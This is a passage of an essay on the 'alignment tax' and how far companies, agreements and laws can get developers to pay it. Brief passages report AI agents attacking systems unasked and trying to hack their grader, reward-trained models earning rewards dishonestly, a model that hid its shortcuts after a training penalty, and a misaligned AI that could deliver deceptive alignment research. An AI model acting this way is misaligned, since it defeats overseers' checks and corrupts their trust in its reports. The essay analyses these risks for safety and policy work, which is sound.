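Some of these payments followed incidents that frightened the people in charge. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a group of OpenAI's agents that attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the program that graded their work. They did little economic damage, but Amodei thought a more capable group with similar goals could be catastrophic. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

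Reputation matters too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the shift towards safety would have a cost but would be worth it to maintain confidence in American AI companies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). Siddiqui linked OpenAI's caution to resignations and to public warnings from former researchers.

Amodei thinks a careful company can turn this kind of pressure on its rivals, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says that when a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done so, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, a company that pays the tax recovers part of it by attracting better staff,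 and its competitors have a reason to pay it too.

Amodei's evidence is his own experience at a company that benefits from this account, and he names no practice that spread this way. The mechanism also works only for measures that job candidates hear about and care about. A company can easily advertise a promise to publish risk reports, but few candidates could tell whether it had spent enough on checking its training data. Amodei also acknowledges that a company has more influence when it leads the field, but that staying in the lead speeds the field up.

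A rival can avoid these voluntary costs by doing nothing, and a company that made a promise can usually withdraw it. Embedded evaluators, outsiders with ongoing access similar to an employee's, could at least make it harder to break a promise quietly. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September 2026 without waiting for its competitors, and had begun working with them by November. They can report that the company has broken a promise, but unlike a bank's regulator, they cannot fine it.

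### Safety policies that depend on rivals

The large AI companies have written policies on which dangerous abilities they test for, which protections they will then put in place, and what happens if a competitor doesn't take similar care. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if competitors didn't when it revised its policy in February 2026. Two other companies had already made some of their commitments conditional.

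The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had actually changed and that relaxing its requirements would not meaningfully increase it. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* presents its measures partly as recommendations for the whole industry and states that Google's adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

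A sensible argument supports such clauses. If a rival has already released a dangerous system, a careful company may reduce the total danger very little by holding back its own, which is again the problem of the single holdout.

The clauses also let the least careful company lower the standard for the rest. Suppose OpenAI's protections rate 8 out of 10 and a rival releases a similar system with protections that rate 3. OpenAI could drop to 4 and still be more protective than the rival. A third company at 7 could then point to two competitors with weaker protections. OpenAI's other conditions are meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them. A company with a policy like this is willing to pay the tax if its rivals do, but may decline to if they don't.

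### The attempt to agree on limits

Many people who build these systems want a way for everyone to slow down together. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development.

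On 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin reports that they wanted shared rules so that cautious companies would not fall behind, and that they wanted the first limit to depend on whether people could still monitor what the models do.

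Under this proposal, companies would give up capability they could have built. Only part of that loss is alignment tax. Altman and Brockman want limits even on a perfectly aligned AI, because people might be unable to control something vastly beyond their understanding. Companies would therefore have to respect the limits even if the alignment tax fell to zero.

The proposal leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, and what would happen to a company that did not. The last two gaps are serious, because the more capability companies have to give up under an agreement, the larger the penalty for cheating has to be. A company could also avoid these limits by not joining.

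### The dispute over perplexity

Any limit needs a measure of capability, and OpenAI suggested perplexity. A language model reads a text one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity measures how surprised the model is, on average, by what comes next:

loss = −(1/N) × the sum of log p(correct token)

perplexity = e^loss

Here N is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, the same as guessing between two equally likely tokens. Better models have lower scores, so an agreement would bar every company's base model from scoring below a set level.

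A limit based on perplexity has some advantages over a limit on compute. If researchers found a way to train the same model with half as many chips, a company could build a much better model without breaking a compute limit, but the improvement would show up in the model's perplexity. A METR employee made a similar point in a comment that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, although the employee was not sure that perplexity was the right measure either. Pachocki had published OpenAI's scores the week before the proposal. He acknowledged that they gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, so OpenAI accepted a small competitive disadvantage to start the discussion.

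Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to collaborate on shared measures. He agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he thought it had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

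The main problem with a limit based on perplexity is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives an example from Kaplan's figures. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, both have a loss of about 0.904, or a perplexity of about 2.5, so the limit would treat them as equals. But on the capability index that Anthropic uses, GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5.

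Kaplan also warned that a limit on pretraining would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thought might be more dangerous. This worry is reasonable for alignment in particular, because a system trained to earn rewards can learn to earn them dishonestly, as in the warehouse example. A badly chosen limit could therefore raise the alignment tax by pushing companies towards systems that are harder to align, even though the agreement was meant to give them time to pay the tax.

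*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) estimates the size of this loophole from open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. Among models whose base versions had the same perplexity, capability still rose 52 percent as fast as it did among the best open-weight models, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. A limit might therefore halve the speed of progress at most, and would probably slow it by less, since companies that could no longer improve pretraining would work harder on everything else. Ivanov doubts that the 52 percent figure applies reliably to the leading companies' closed models.

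Perplexity also depends on the text. Each company measures it on its own private code, so a score of 0.80 at one company could come from a more capable model than a score of 0.75 at another. A common test would make the scores comparable, but someone would have to keep its text out of every company's training data, because a model predicts a passage unusually well if it has seen it before. Kaplan suggested embedded evaluators, who could check whether the text had been kept out.

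These objections are strong reasons not to rely on perplexity alone, but weaker reasons to reject a limit altogether. Pachocki had proposed using loss together with other measurements. Both companies have now published figures they used to keep secret, which makes an agreement somewhat easier to design, but neither has said it will stop at a particular number.

### Help from governments

Companies may not be free to make such an agreement by themselves. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He didn't explain the difficulty there, but competition law generally restricts agreements between rivals on how much to produce or how fast to improve their products.

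The US government has so far preferred voluntary promises. In September 2026, six AI companies signed an accord at the White House that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no legally binding rules, according to Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

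The signatories agreed to pay for inspections and paperwork. The accord does not oblige them to delay a model or give up any capability, so a company could keep every promise in it and pay almost none of the alignment tax. Audits could still help prepare for a stronger agreement, because a company is more likely to accept delays or lost capability if it can check that its rivals are accepting them too.

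Governments have agreed on even less with one another. Amodei's plan ends with coordination between democratic and authoritarian states, and he takes seriously how hard it would be to check that each side complies. He welcomed the steps the United States and China have taken towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline may prevent a misunderstanding from getting worse, but it doesn't require either country to slow down or align its systems.

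### What the law requires

Laws can require safety work from companies that would never do it voluntarily. The table lists the main duties that the European Union, California and New York have written into law.

| Law | Whom it covers | Main duties | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for the most powerful general-purpose models | Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | Test models, assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents, protect models from theft | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
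| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Mainly makers of AI for sensitive uses, such as hiring and medical devices | Manage risks, keep records, allow human oversight, ensure accuracy | The same |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models and serious incidents | $1 million per violation |
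| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Publish safety plans, report serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine the models' developers a year later. California's law took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law.

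The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems under an amendment in force since July. The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). A company selling software that ranks job applicants therefore has sixteen more months to comply.

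Most of these duties concern testing and reporting. Under SB 53, a large developer must explain how it assesses catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model escapes its developer's control, but the law sets no score that the model must reach. A developer could therefore comply by describing weak precautions and following them. The law does make some voluntary promises enforceable, because a company must follow the framework it publishes. But the company can change that framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons, so it is less likely to be penalized for withdrawing a promise than for breaking one.

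The EU's rules for powerful models come closest to imposing the alignment tax, because developers must reduce serious risks as well as report them. The Commission's code of practice, which companies can follow to show compliance, lists loss of control as one of those risks. If a developer had to retrain a model to reduce that risk, the retraining would be part of the tax. The high-risk rules have less to do with intent alignment. They may make a hiring tool more accurate and easier to oversee, but they mostly do not address a highly capable system that tries to do something its developer never wanted.

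A developer can avoid the EU's rules by keeping a model out of the European market, and a smaller company can stay below California's revenue threshold. Other companies face fines that are small relative to their revenue. An EU fine of three percent of annual revenue equals about eleven days' revenue. California's maximum for one violation is less than a day's revenue for the smallest company subject to the full rules, and a much smaller share for the leading ones. Fines of this size may be enough to make a company file a report, but they would probably not persuade it to hold back a product worth billions.

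Amodei wants Congress to go further. In his November essay, he proposes a federal law that would require developers to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, admit embedded evaluators, limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, and advance the most capable models at a controlled pace. The last two requirements would make companies give up time or capability, which the state laws do not. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his proposals got a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Federal legislation had largely stalled by the end of November, though that could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

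### What compliance costs

The best-known official estimates come from the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. The Commission estimated that meeting the high-risk requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average system worth about €170,000, and that verifying compliance would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. Together these come to 5 to 9 percent of the system's value, a noticeable expense for a small software company.

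Renda and colleagues' study for the Commission found a larger cost for companies without a quality management system, the set of procedures a company uses to control how it designs and tests its products. They estimated that setting one up would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year for upkeep. A company would normally pay the setup cost once, however many products it sold.

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimates that the hardware and energy used to train GPT-4 cost about $40 million, and that the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. The highest estimate for a quality management system, including a year's maintenance, is about 1 percent of the GPT-4 figure and about 0.05 percent of $1 billion.

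The comparison is rough because the Commission estimated compliance costs for products such as hiring tools. Developers of frontier models need specialised tests and highly paid staff, and they may hire outside experts to attack a model before its release. But even if their compliance cost ten times the top estimate, it would be about half a percent of the cost of a $1 billion training run.

Delay can cost far more than compliance. If a new model would bring in an extra $1 billion every three months, a six-week delay would lose about $460 million in sales, roughly a hundred times the larger compliance bill. These sales figures are invented, and the company may recover some of the money later, but they show why a developer might accept years of reporting requirements and still fight a rule that could delay a release. So the low cost of complying with current laws is poor evidence that companies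 would accept a law requiring alignment.

### Will customers pay without being asked?

Perhaps neither laws nor agreements are necessary, because the market will pay for alignment as part of what makes a good product. Customers don't want an assistant that deletes their files or lies about having finished a job, so companies that sell reliable systems should win business from those that don't. As AI systems take on more important work, mistakes become more expensive, and customers should be willing to pay more to avoid them.

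The computer scientist Boaz Barak sees some truth in this. In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, he treats safety as a capability and expects it to become critical to AI's usefulness as AI acts more independently. But he argues that AI is improving faster than markets and other institutions can adapt, and that technical work on safety also takes time.

His main example is aviation. Airlines and their passengers have an obvious interest in avoiding crashes, and commercial aviation now has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights. Yet deaths per passenger-kilometre took 50 years to fall by a factor of about 100, an average of roughly 9 percent a year. An industry would have to cut its death rate by 60 percent every year to achieve the same improvement in five years.

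Barak thinks AI safety is harder in other ways too. An airline can count how many of its planes land safely, but a general-purpose AI can go wrong in as many ways as human intelligence can, so customers can't use a single number to see which system is safest. People can also be slow to act on a danger they know about. In 1996, researchers found weaknesses in MD5, a method for checking that nobody has altered a file. Practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems still used MD5 in 2020.

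The aviation example may overstate what markets can do, because governments have investigated crashes and grounded unsafe planes for most of that time, so customers did not produce the improvement on their own. But software companies can correct a fault in millions of copies at once, while an airline has to modify its planes one by one. AI companies might therefore respond to a known problem much faster than aviation did, provided they discover it before it does irreparable harm.

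How much safety customers will pay for probably depends on how much of it they can see. A business soon notices if an AI agent ruins its accounts, and it can switch to another supplier. It is much less likely to notice that a system behaves well only while people can check its work, so it may choose the cheaper product. Even a buyer who could tell the difference might not pay extra to prevent a disaster that would mostly hurt other people, and giving the market more time to adapt would not change that.

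Barak proposes that developers always spend a fixed and sufficiently large fraction of their compute on safety research, monitoring and other protections, rather than wait for customers to demand it or for future AI systems to solve the problem. But a company that sets aside a quarter of its chips has fewer left for its products, so it would need either unusual determination or some assurance that its rivals were doing the same.

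Legislatures may be too slow to give that assurance. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei) compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello while an army cuts down his forest. After California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, the state took about a year to enact SB 53 in its place. The EU has delayed its high-risk rules until more than three years after the AI Act became law. In the meantime, a developer that skips most of the alignment tax is breaking no law and may not lose many customers.

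## Which deserves more effort, reducing or paying?

A developer will adopt an alignment method if the alignment tax, T, is no greater than the developer's willingness to pay, W. Research lowers T, while persuasion, agreements and laws raise W. Anyone dividing money or staff between the two routes can therefore compare how much each would raise the chance that T ≤ W, and at what cost.

### Comparing the tax with willingness to pay

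Suppose the tax on a safety method is equally likely to be 5, 20 or 80 percent, and developers will accept at most 10 percent. They will adopt the method only if the tax is 5 percent, so the chance of adoption is one in three. If research halves the tax, the possibilities become 2.5, 10 and 40 percent, and developers would accept the first two. If persuasion instead doubles the tax they will accept to 20 percent, they would accept a tax of 5 or 20 percent. Either route raises the chance of adoption to two in three, so the better choice is whichever takes less effort.

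Halving T and doubling W have the same effect on adoption, because the condition depends only on the ratio T/W. The size of the effect depends on how likely the tax is to be just above what developers will accept. In this example, there is a one-in-three chance that the tax is 20 percent, which is low enough for either change to make it acceptable. If the tax could instead be anywhere from 0.001 to 10,000 percent, with each tenfold step equally likely, the chance of adoption would be 57 percent, because four of the seven steps lie below 10 percent. Halving T or doubling W would add only 4 percentage points, and a tenfold improvement in either would add 14. Hebbar's possibilities for the tax cover an even wider range, so modest success in reducing the tax or getting developers to pay it may change the odds very little.

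Halving the tax through research and doubling developers' willingness to pay it through persuasion make adoption equally likely, but research leaves developers who adopt the method paying 2.5 or 10 percent, rather than 5 or 20 percent. Research also tends to last, since a published method remains known, while a company can withdraw a promise, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. But willingness to pay can carry over to a new generation of AI systems for which the old method no longer works.

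### Importance against cost

Christiano compared the two routes in his 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours. He thought the outcome depended most on how hard alignment turns out to be, and next on how people behave: how much they invest, how well they reach agreements, and how far they will change their plans to avoid a catastrophe. He thought technical research done in advance explained less of the variation in outcomes than behaviour did, but was much easier to increase. He said ten percent more research would be "incredibly cheap", while a similarly large change in how people behave would be "a kind of epic project".

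The example with seven tenfold steps shows how both claims can be true. Suppose a donor could pay for research that cuts the tax by a tenth, which adds about 0.65 percentage points to the chance of adoption. The same money could pay for a campaign with a 1 percent chance of raising willingness to pay tenfold. Success would add 14 points, so the campaign adds 0.14 points on average. Research is the better purchase here, even though politics matters more. If the campaign had a 5 percent chance of success, it would be slightly better than the research. The choice therefore depends on the chance that a campaign will change what governments and companies do, which is very hard to estimate.

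Events since 2018 support Christiano's claim about variation. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* contrasts Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 with its successor in Paris in early 2025, where US Vice President JD Vance said he was "not here to talk about AI safety". Lawfare traces a similar change at the G7, whose documents moved from growing concern about safety to messages about prosperity. Interest in safety later returned. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz (2026) remarks that the US government's response to Anthropic's Mythos model would have sounded fantastical a few months earlier.

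It is less clear that anyone can cause such swings on purpose. Transformer's possible explanations for the decline include changes of government, competing priorities and a stronger sense of competition over AI, none of which campaigners control. But they can prepare for the next swing. Mowshowitz compares the situation to early 2020, when governments adopted lockdowns and trillions of dollars in cash payments that would have seemed absurd shortly before, and when better planning in January and February would have been very valuable. Working out how inspectors could check a data centre takes much less effort than changing a government's mind. This work has no effect until the government changes its mind for some other reason, but it may then matter a great deal.

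Segerie (2026) goes further in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, arguing that political will is now scarcer than research. In his view, good practices already exist but companies don't apply them, and a serious regulatory regime, even a national one, would probably remove most of the risk. He attributes the lack of political will to low awareness, since most of the people who make and explain AI policy do not believe the problem exists. This is a good argument for spending more on persuasion if current practices are enough to align much more capable systems. If they are not, a regime that enforced them could still slow developers down, but it would require the wrong methods.

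AI systems that do research themselves make research easier relative to persuasion, because a company can put thousands of them to work on alignment, whereas a treaty still depends on the decisions of people and institutions. Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, makes this point about politics in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He also points out that even if AI systems do all the alignment work, it matters how much time they have to do it. If they eventually do 99 percent of the work, a 10 percent increase in today's human research would add only 0.1 percent to the total, though it might add much more if it set the direction for everything that followed. An agreement that gave the AI systems two years instead of one would double the time available for almost all of the work.

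### When one route cannot replace the other

In the example with taxes of 5, 20 and 80 percent, halving the tax and doubling developers' willingness to pay work equally well when the tax is 20 percent. At 5 percent, developers adopt the method anyway, so neither effort is needed. At 80 percent, even doing both fails, because developers would face a tax of 40 percent and accept only 20.

When the alignment tax is low, persuasion adds little beyond making sure that developers know a low-tax method exists. When the tax is very high, there may be no method that works at any level of tax developers could bear. Making them more willing to pay then does not produce an aligned system, and they must choose between delaying, stopping and building an unaligned one.

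A delay helps by giving research more time to reduce the tax. Suppose the tax is 80 percent and research halves it every two years. Developers who will accept a 10 percent tax have to wait six years, while those who will accept 20 percent have to wait four. The two routes now help each other, since faster research and greater willingness to pay both shorten the wait. But developers will wait only if they were already willing to give up those four or six years of progress.

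Policymakers can also use research to learn how large T is. Suppose raising willingness to pay from 10 to 20 percent takes 5 units of political effort, and raising it to 80 percent takes 50. A government that doesn't know the tax must use 50 units to be sure of covering all three possibilities. If it learns the tax first, it needs 0, 5 or 50 units, which averages about 18. It should therefore be willing to use up to 32 units to find out, even if the research does nothing to lower the tax.

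*Paths and waystations in AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025) treats this kind of knowledge as a separate part of developing AI safely. It divides the work into safety progress, which makes a given level of capability easier to reach safely; risk evaluation, which means finding out how dangerous the next step is; and capability restraint, which means holding back when the next step is too dangerous. Christiano's choice between reducing and paying the tax covers safety progress and restraint but leaves out risk evaluation. Without it, a developer might accept a far higher tax than necessary or, more worryingly, assume that a low-tax method had worked.

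Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described in 2023 how each route can help the other. Technical research can raise W, because a single convincing demonstration of an AI system deceiving its trainers could greatly strengthen the case for binding standards. Raising W can also bring more money into lowering T. If standards stopped companies from releasing systems they could not show to be safe, anyone who found an attractive alignment method could expect a large financial reward.

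### The case for a halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in 2025 for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. They think alignment is too hard for researchers to solve in time, and perhaps too hard for people to solve at all at their present intelligence. They would use the halt to find ways to make people intelligent enough to solve it. According to Carlsmith, they compare the effort needed with the Second World War, in which the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people and spent about $6 trillion in today's dollars.

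Soares's earlier work helps explain why he and Yudkowsky don't rely on a careful company to finish first. *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead* describes an imagined project a year away from an AI that could improve itself, and lists discoveries that might force its developers to redesign or retrain much of the system. They might want an alarm for dangerous thoughts but find the system's thoughts spread across many parts, in an internal language that keeps changing. They might forbid it to think about deceiving people and find that it can no longer ask its programmers useful questions. Each repair could take months. Soares and Yudkowsky concluded that a careful group would need more than a year's lead over its rivals.

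Soares wrote the list in 2017 and later added that the real difficulty was more basic. Developers might glimpse a system planning to kill everyone and have no idea how to change its mind. Training it until the warning disappeared could teach it to hide its planning. Google's accidental penalty, which made a model stop mentioning many of the shortcuts it took, is a mild example of the same effect. If Soares is right, developers couldn't pay the tax just by spending 50 percent more time, as in Yudkowsky's 2017 proposition, because nobody currently knows how to solve the problem.

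A halt also has the advantage of simplicity. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* reports that Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher compared four possible futures and preferred one in which countries build the means to switch AI development off and then halt it. The essay interprets their work as showing that this strategy depends on the fewest conditions. A plan with fewer conditions can be more likely to succeed even if each condition is less likely to be met. For example, a plan that needs five independent conditions, each with an 80 percent chance, succeeds 33 percent of the time, while a plan that needs two independent conditions, each with a 60 percent chance, succeeds 36 percent of the time.

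How long a halt could last is a harder problem. Governments can watch the factories that make advanced chips and the data centres that use them, but they can't easily watch people improving algorithms. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of AI performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a share s of the leading developer's compute would catch up with a paused leader after

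8 × log₂(1/s) months.

A project with 10 percent of the compute would need a little over two years, and one with 1 percent would need about four and a half. The estimate has a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months, so the project with 10 percent might need between 17 months and almost four years.

Progress would probably slow down if most researchers stopped and experiments became harder to run, though AI systems that do research could speed it up again. Carlsmith expects that a large coalition could maintain a halt for at least a few years, which he thinks would be the most valuable years for alignment research, but he doubts it could last for decades. He also expects that enhancing the intelligence of biological brains will take more than a decade. If he is right about both, Yudkowsky and Soares's halt would probably end before the enhanced researchers had finished their work.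 A halt of a few years would suit a plan in which AI systems do the alignment research, but Yudkowsky and Soares trust that plan least.

### Carlsmith on restraint

Carlsmith supports restraint but does not want the field to abandon technical work. Some forms of restraint need no agreement. A developer can do what he calls burning a lead, such as spending a six-month lead on safety without falling behind. It can also drop out of the race and publish safety research for the others. Neither step controls what rivals do, so he concentrates on international agreements, where he thinks the difficulties are greatest.

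Carlsmith first asks how long a perfectly organised world would wait. Delay does harm even there, because people keep dying of causes that a safe superintelligence might cure, and civilisation remains exposed to other disasters. He puts the first risk at about 0.75 percent per person per year and the second at about 0.1 percent per year. Another year's delay is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by more than the risk it adds. A year of research that cut the danger from 20 to 18 percent would be well worth the wait, but a year that cut it from 1 to 0.95 percent would not, because that reduction is smaller than either of the risks from delay. He concludes that such a world would probably wait several years, but he criticises campaigners who would demand near-certainty before allowing AI development to continue.

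The philosopher Nick Bostrom did a similar calculation for people alive today and found that they should accept a delay of a few years at most. Carlsmith objects that this ignores future generations, and thinks Bostrom's figure for the yearly risk of death is too high.

Carlsmith is also more hopeful about agreements than the two-developer model would suggest. In that model a developer's best choice does not depend on what its rival does. He describes two countries for which it does:

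| What happens | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| A country builds superintelligence first | 50% |
| Its rival builds superintelligence first | 60% |
| Both go slowly | 10% |

If the rival is rushing, the country has good reason to rush too, because it thinks its own system is safer and it would rather win. But if the rival is going slowly, rushing raises the chance of extinction from 10 to 50 percent. Suppose the country values a world that it leads at 1 and a world shaped by both countries at m. Going slowly is better when 0.9 × m is more than 0.5, so m only has to be above 0.56. Each country will then hold back as long as it expects the other to, as firms can in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model. Governments may therefore cause a race by assuming that their rivals will cheat.

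As with the two developers, a voluntary bargain works only if both sides take the danger seriously, so persuading a sceptical government has to come first.

Carlsmith also worries about risks of restraint other than lost time. An international body strong enough to stop AI development everywhere would hold enormous power that somebody could abuse. Democracies might lose their lead to authoritarian states. An agreement also needs a way to approve the next step once it is safe, and inspectors can't judge a safety case without seeing how the system works. If some inspectors come from a rival country, the developer must assume that its secrets will leak. These problems grow as a halt gets longer or stricter, so supporters of restraint have a reason to want alignment research to go quickly.

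### Plans for different amounts of political will

In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, set out Plans A to D, ordered from the one that assumes the most political will to the one that assumes the least. More political will would give developers more lead time. Researchers can ask what would help most under each plan, so they don't have to choose one strategy before anyone knows how governments will behave.

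The most ambitious plan is in *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario by Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and four colleagues from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group. In it, the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Both countries know where the existing chips are, jointly control the supply of new ones, audit each other's data centres and share their AI research. The group presents this as a recommendation, not a forecast. Thomas Larsen, one of the six, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the change should take place over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

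*AI 2040* also describes Plan S, a full shutdown. As Mowshowitz explains, it rejects this plan because the agreement would probably be unstable. People would give up the benefits of AI with nothing in return, and a sudden collapse could be very dangerous. Plan A keeps AI progress going slowly and pays citizens a growing share of the proceeds. One reader on the Alignment Forum replied that a shutdown could be made safer by reducing the number of chips and banning research into better ones. Anyone who left the agreement would then need a long time to catch up, which would allow time to negotiate a new one.

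Plan A might not last either. In the discussion under Mowshowitz's article, a member of the team estimated a chance of about 50 percent that the deal would collapse or badly weaken before the end of the scenario, and about 10 percent that a secret project would reach AI better than top human experts without detection. The team assumes that such a project would have about one thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal. By Carlsmith's formula, it would match their pre-deal systems in a little over three years. That is compatible with the 10 percent estimate, because the project would have to get well past those systems, and inspectors would make it hard to use the best legal AI for the research. But 10 percent is plausible only if secret algorithmic progress is much slower than open progress has been.

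Other critics doubt that the countries would sign. Two commentators whom Mowshowitz cites think China would refuse any deal that kept it behind and America would refuse any deal that let China catch up. The plan tries to solve Carlsmith's problem of secrets by keeping nothing secret. But another reader on the Alignment Forum warned that newly published techniques might greatly increase the danger from models that anyone can already download, and nobody could withdraw the techniques afterwards.

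Lead time also affects which research is worth doing. A developer with a three-month lead can use only methods that add less than three months, so shortening safety testing from five months to two could determine whether it happens at all. During a ten-year slowdown the same saving would hardly matter, and researchers could work on slow or expensive methods that no competitive market would support. The alignment roadmap published with *AI 2040* assumes the much shorter lead of Plan C, even though the group would prefer Plan A. That seems prudent, because work that succeeds in a few months would still be useful in a ten-year slowdown, while a ten-year research programme would be of little use to a company with a three-month lead.

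### Measures that help without a grand plan

Karnofsky's approach needs less political will than any treaty. He prefers measures that help a little if they partly succeed and a lot if they fully succeed, even if people neglect everything else. He lists alignment research, standards with monitoring, careful AI companies and better security against theft. He thinks individuals should choose among them based largely on what they are good at.

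A low alignment tax is central to Karnofsky's best case. If an alignment method kept working in far more capable systems, and any company could use it without a large tax, aligned AI systems could come to greatly outnumber unaligned ones. Careful developers could then use their systems to improve standards and monitoring, and to slow down or stop developers who would not cooperate. In this way, some developers' greater willingness to pay the tax could make up for others' unwillingness. A small lead might grow quickly if the careful developers used it well, which is partly why Karnofsky values security. A rival that steals a finished model avoids most of the cost of developing it and eliminates the careful company's lead.

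Karnofsky hoped that standards could begin as vague, voluntary promises. A few companies would adopt them, and the rest would find that refusing was awkward and made recruiting harder. Governments would later turn the promises into law. Some of this has happened, as the companies' safety policies and California's law show. But companies have also weakened their promises, and Karnofsky acknowledged the danger that standards would slow the careful companies and let careless ones overtake them. He also disclosed that his wife is the president of Anthropic, which matters because one of his four measures is to help a careful AI company succeed.

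### Automating alignment research

Leike identified alignment research as a use of AI for which a very large performance tax might be bearable. A commercial model that costs 10 percent more than its rivals may lose many of its customers, but a system that does alignment research has none to lose. Leike argues in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that everyone benefits when AI is better aligned, so researchers should share their progress instead of competing.

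Suppose each new generation of AI needs a fixed amount of alignment work, and an AI system could do it for 1 percent of the new model's development cost if there were no tax. If the work costs c and the tax is t, the total is

c × (1 + t).

If work originally costs 1 percent of the development cost, a 1,000 percent tax adds another 10 percent, for a total of 11 percent. A company could afford that, but a tax at the same rate would ruin a commercial product.

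Leike's condition is that the tax on the next generation must not be much higher than the tax on the current one, because otherwise the taxes compound. Suppose the aligned research system needs 11 times as much compute as an unaligned one, and its successor, which does the next round of research, needs 11 times as much again. Work that originally took 1 percent of the available compute would then take 11 percent in the first round and 121 percent in the second, which is more than is available.

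The alignment work might instead be a single project that finds a method that works for AI systems of any capability. The outcome then depends only on whether the project's full cost, X, is less than the amount humanity could raise in time, Y. If the work would cost $2 billion without a tax, a tax of 1,000 percent raises X to $22 billion. If Y is $100 billion, research that halved the tax would save $10 billion but would not change the outcome. Lowering the tax changes the outcome only when X would otherwise exceed Y.

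Leike does not extend this tolerance to delay. If alignment research falls behind capabilities research, developers would have to slow down or pause, which he considers a very difficult coordination problem. He therefore recommends starting early on both development and deployment taxes. His calculations also assume that extra compute can replace lost ability, but the best-of-N experiments showed that it sometimes can't. If an AI researcher is unable to come up with the necessary idea, ten more attempts won't help. People also have to be able to trust the research, and a misaligned system could produce an alignment method that looks sound but serves the system's own goals. This is why Carlsmith thinks making AI researchers safe is such an important target.

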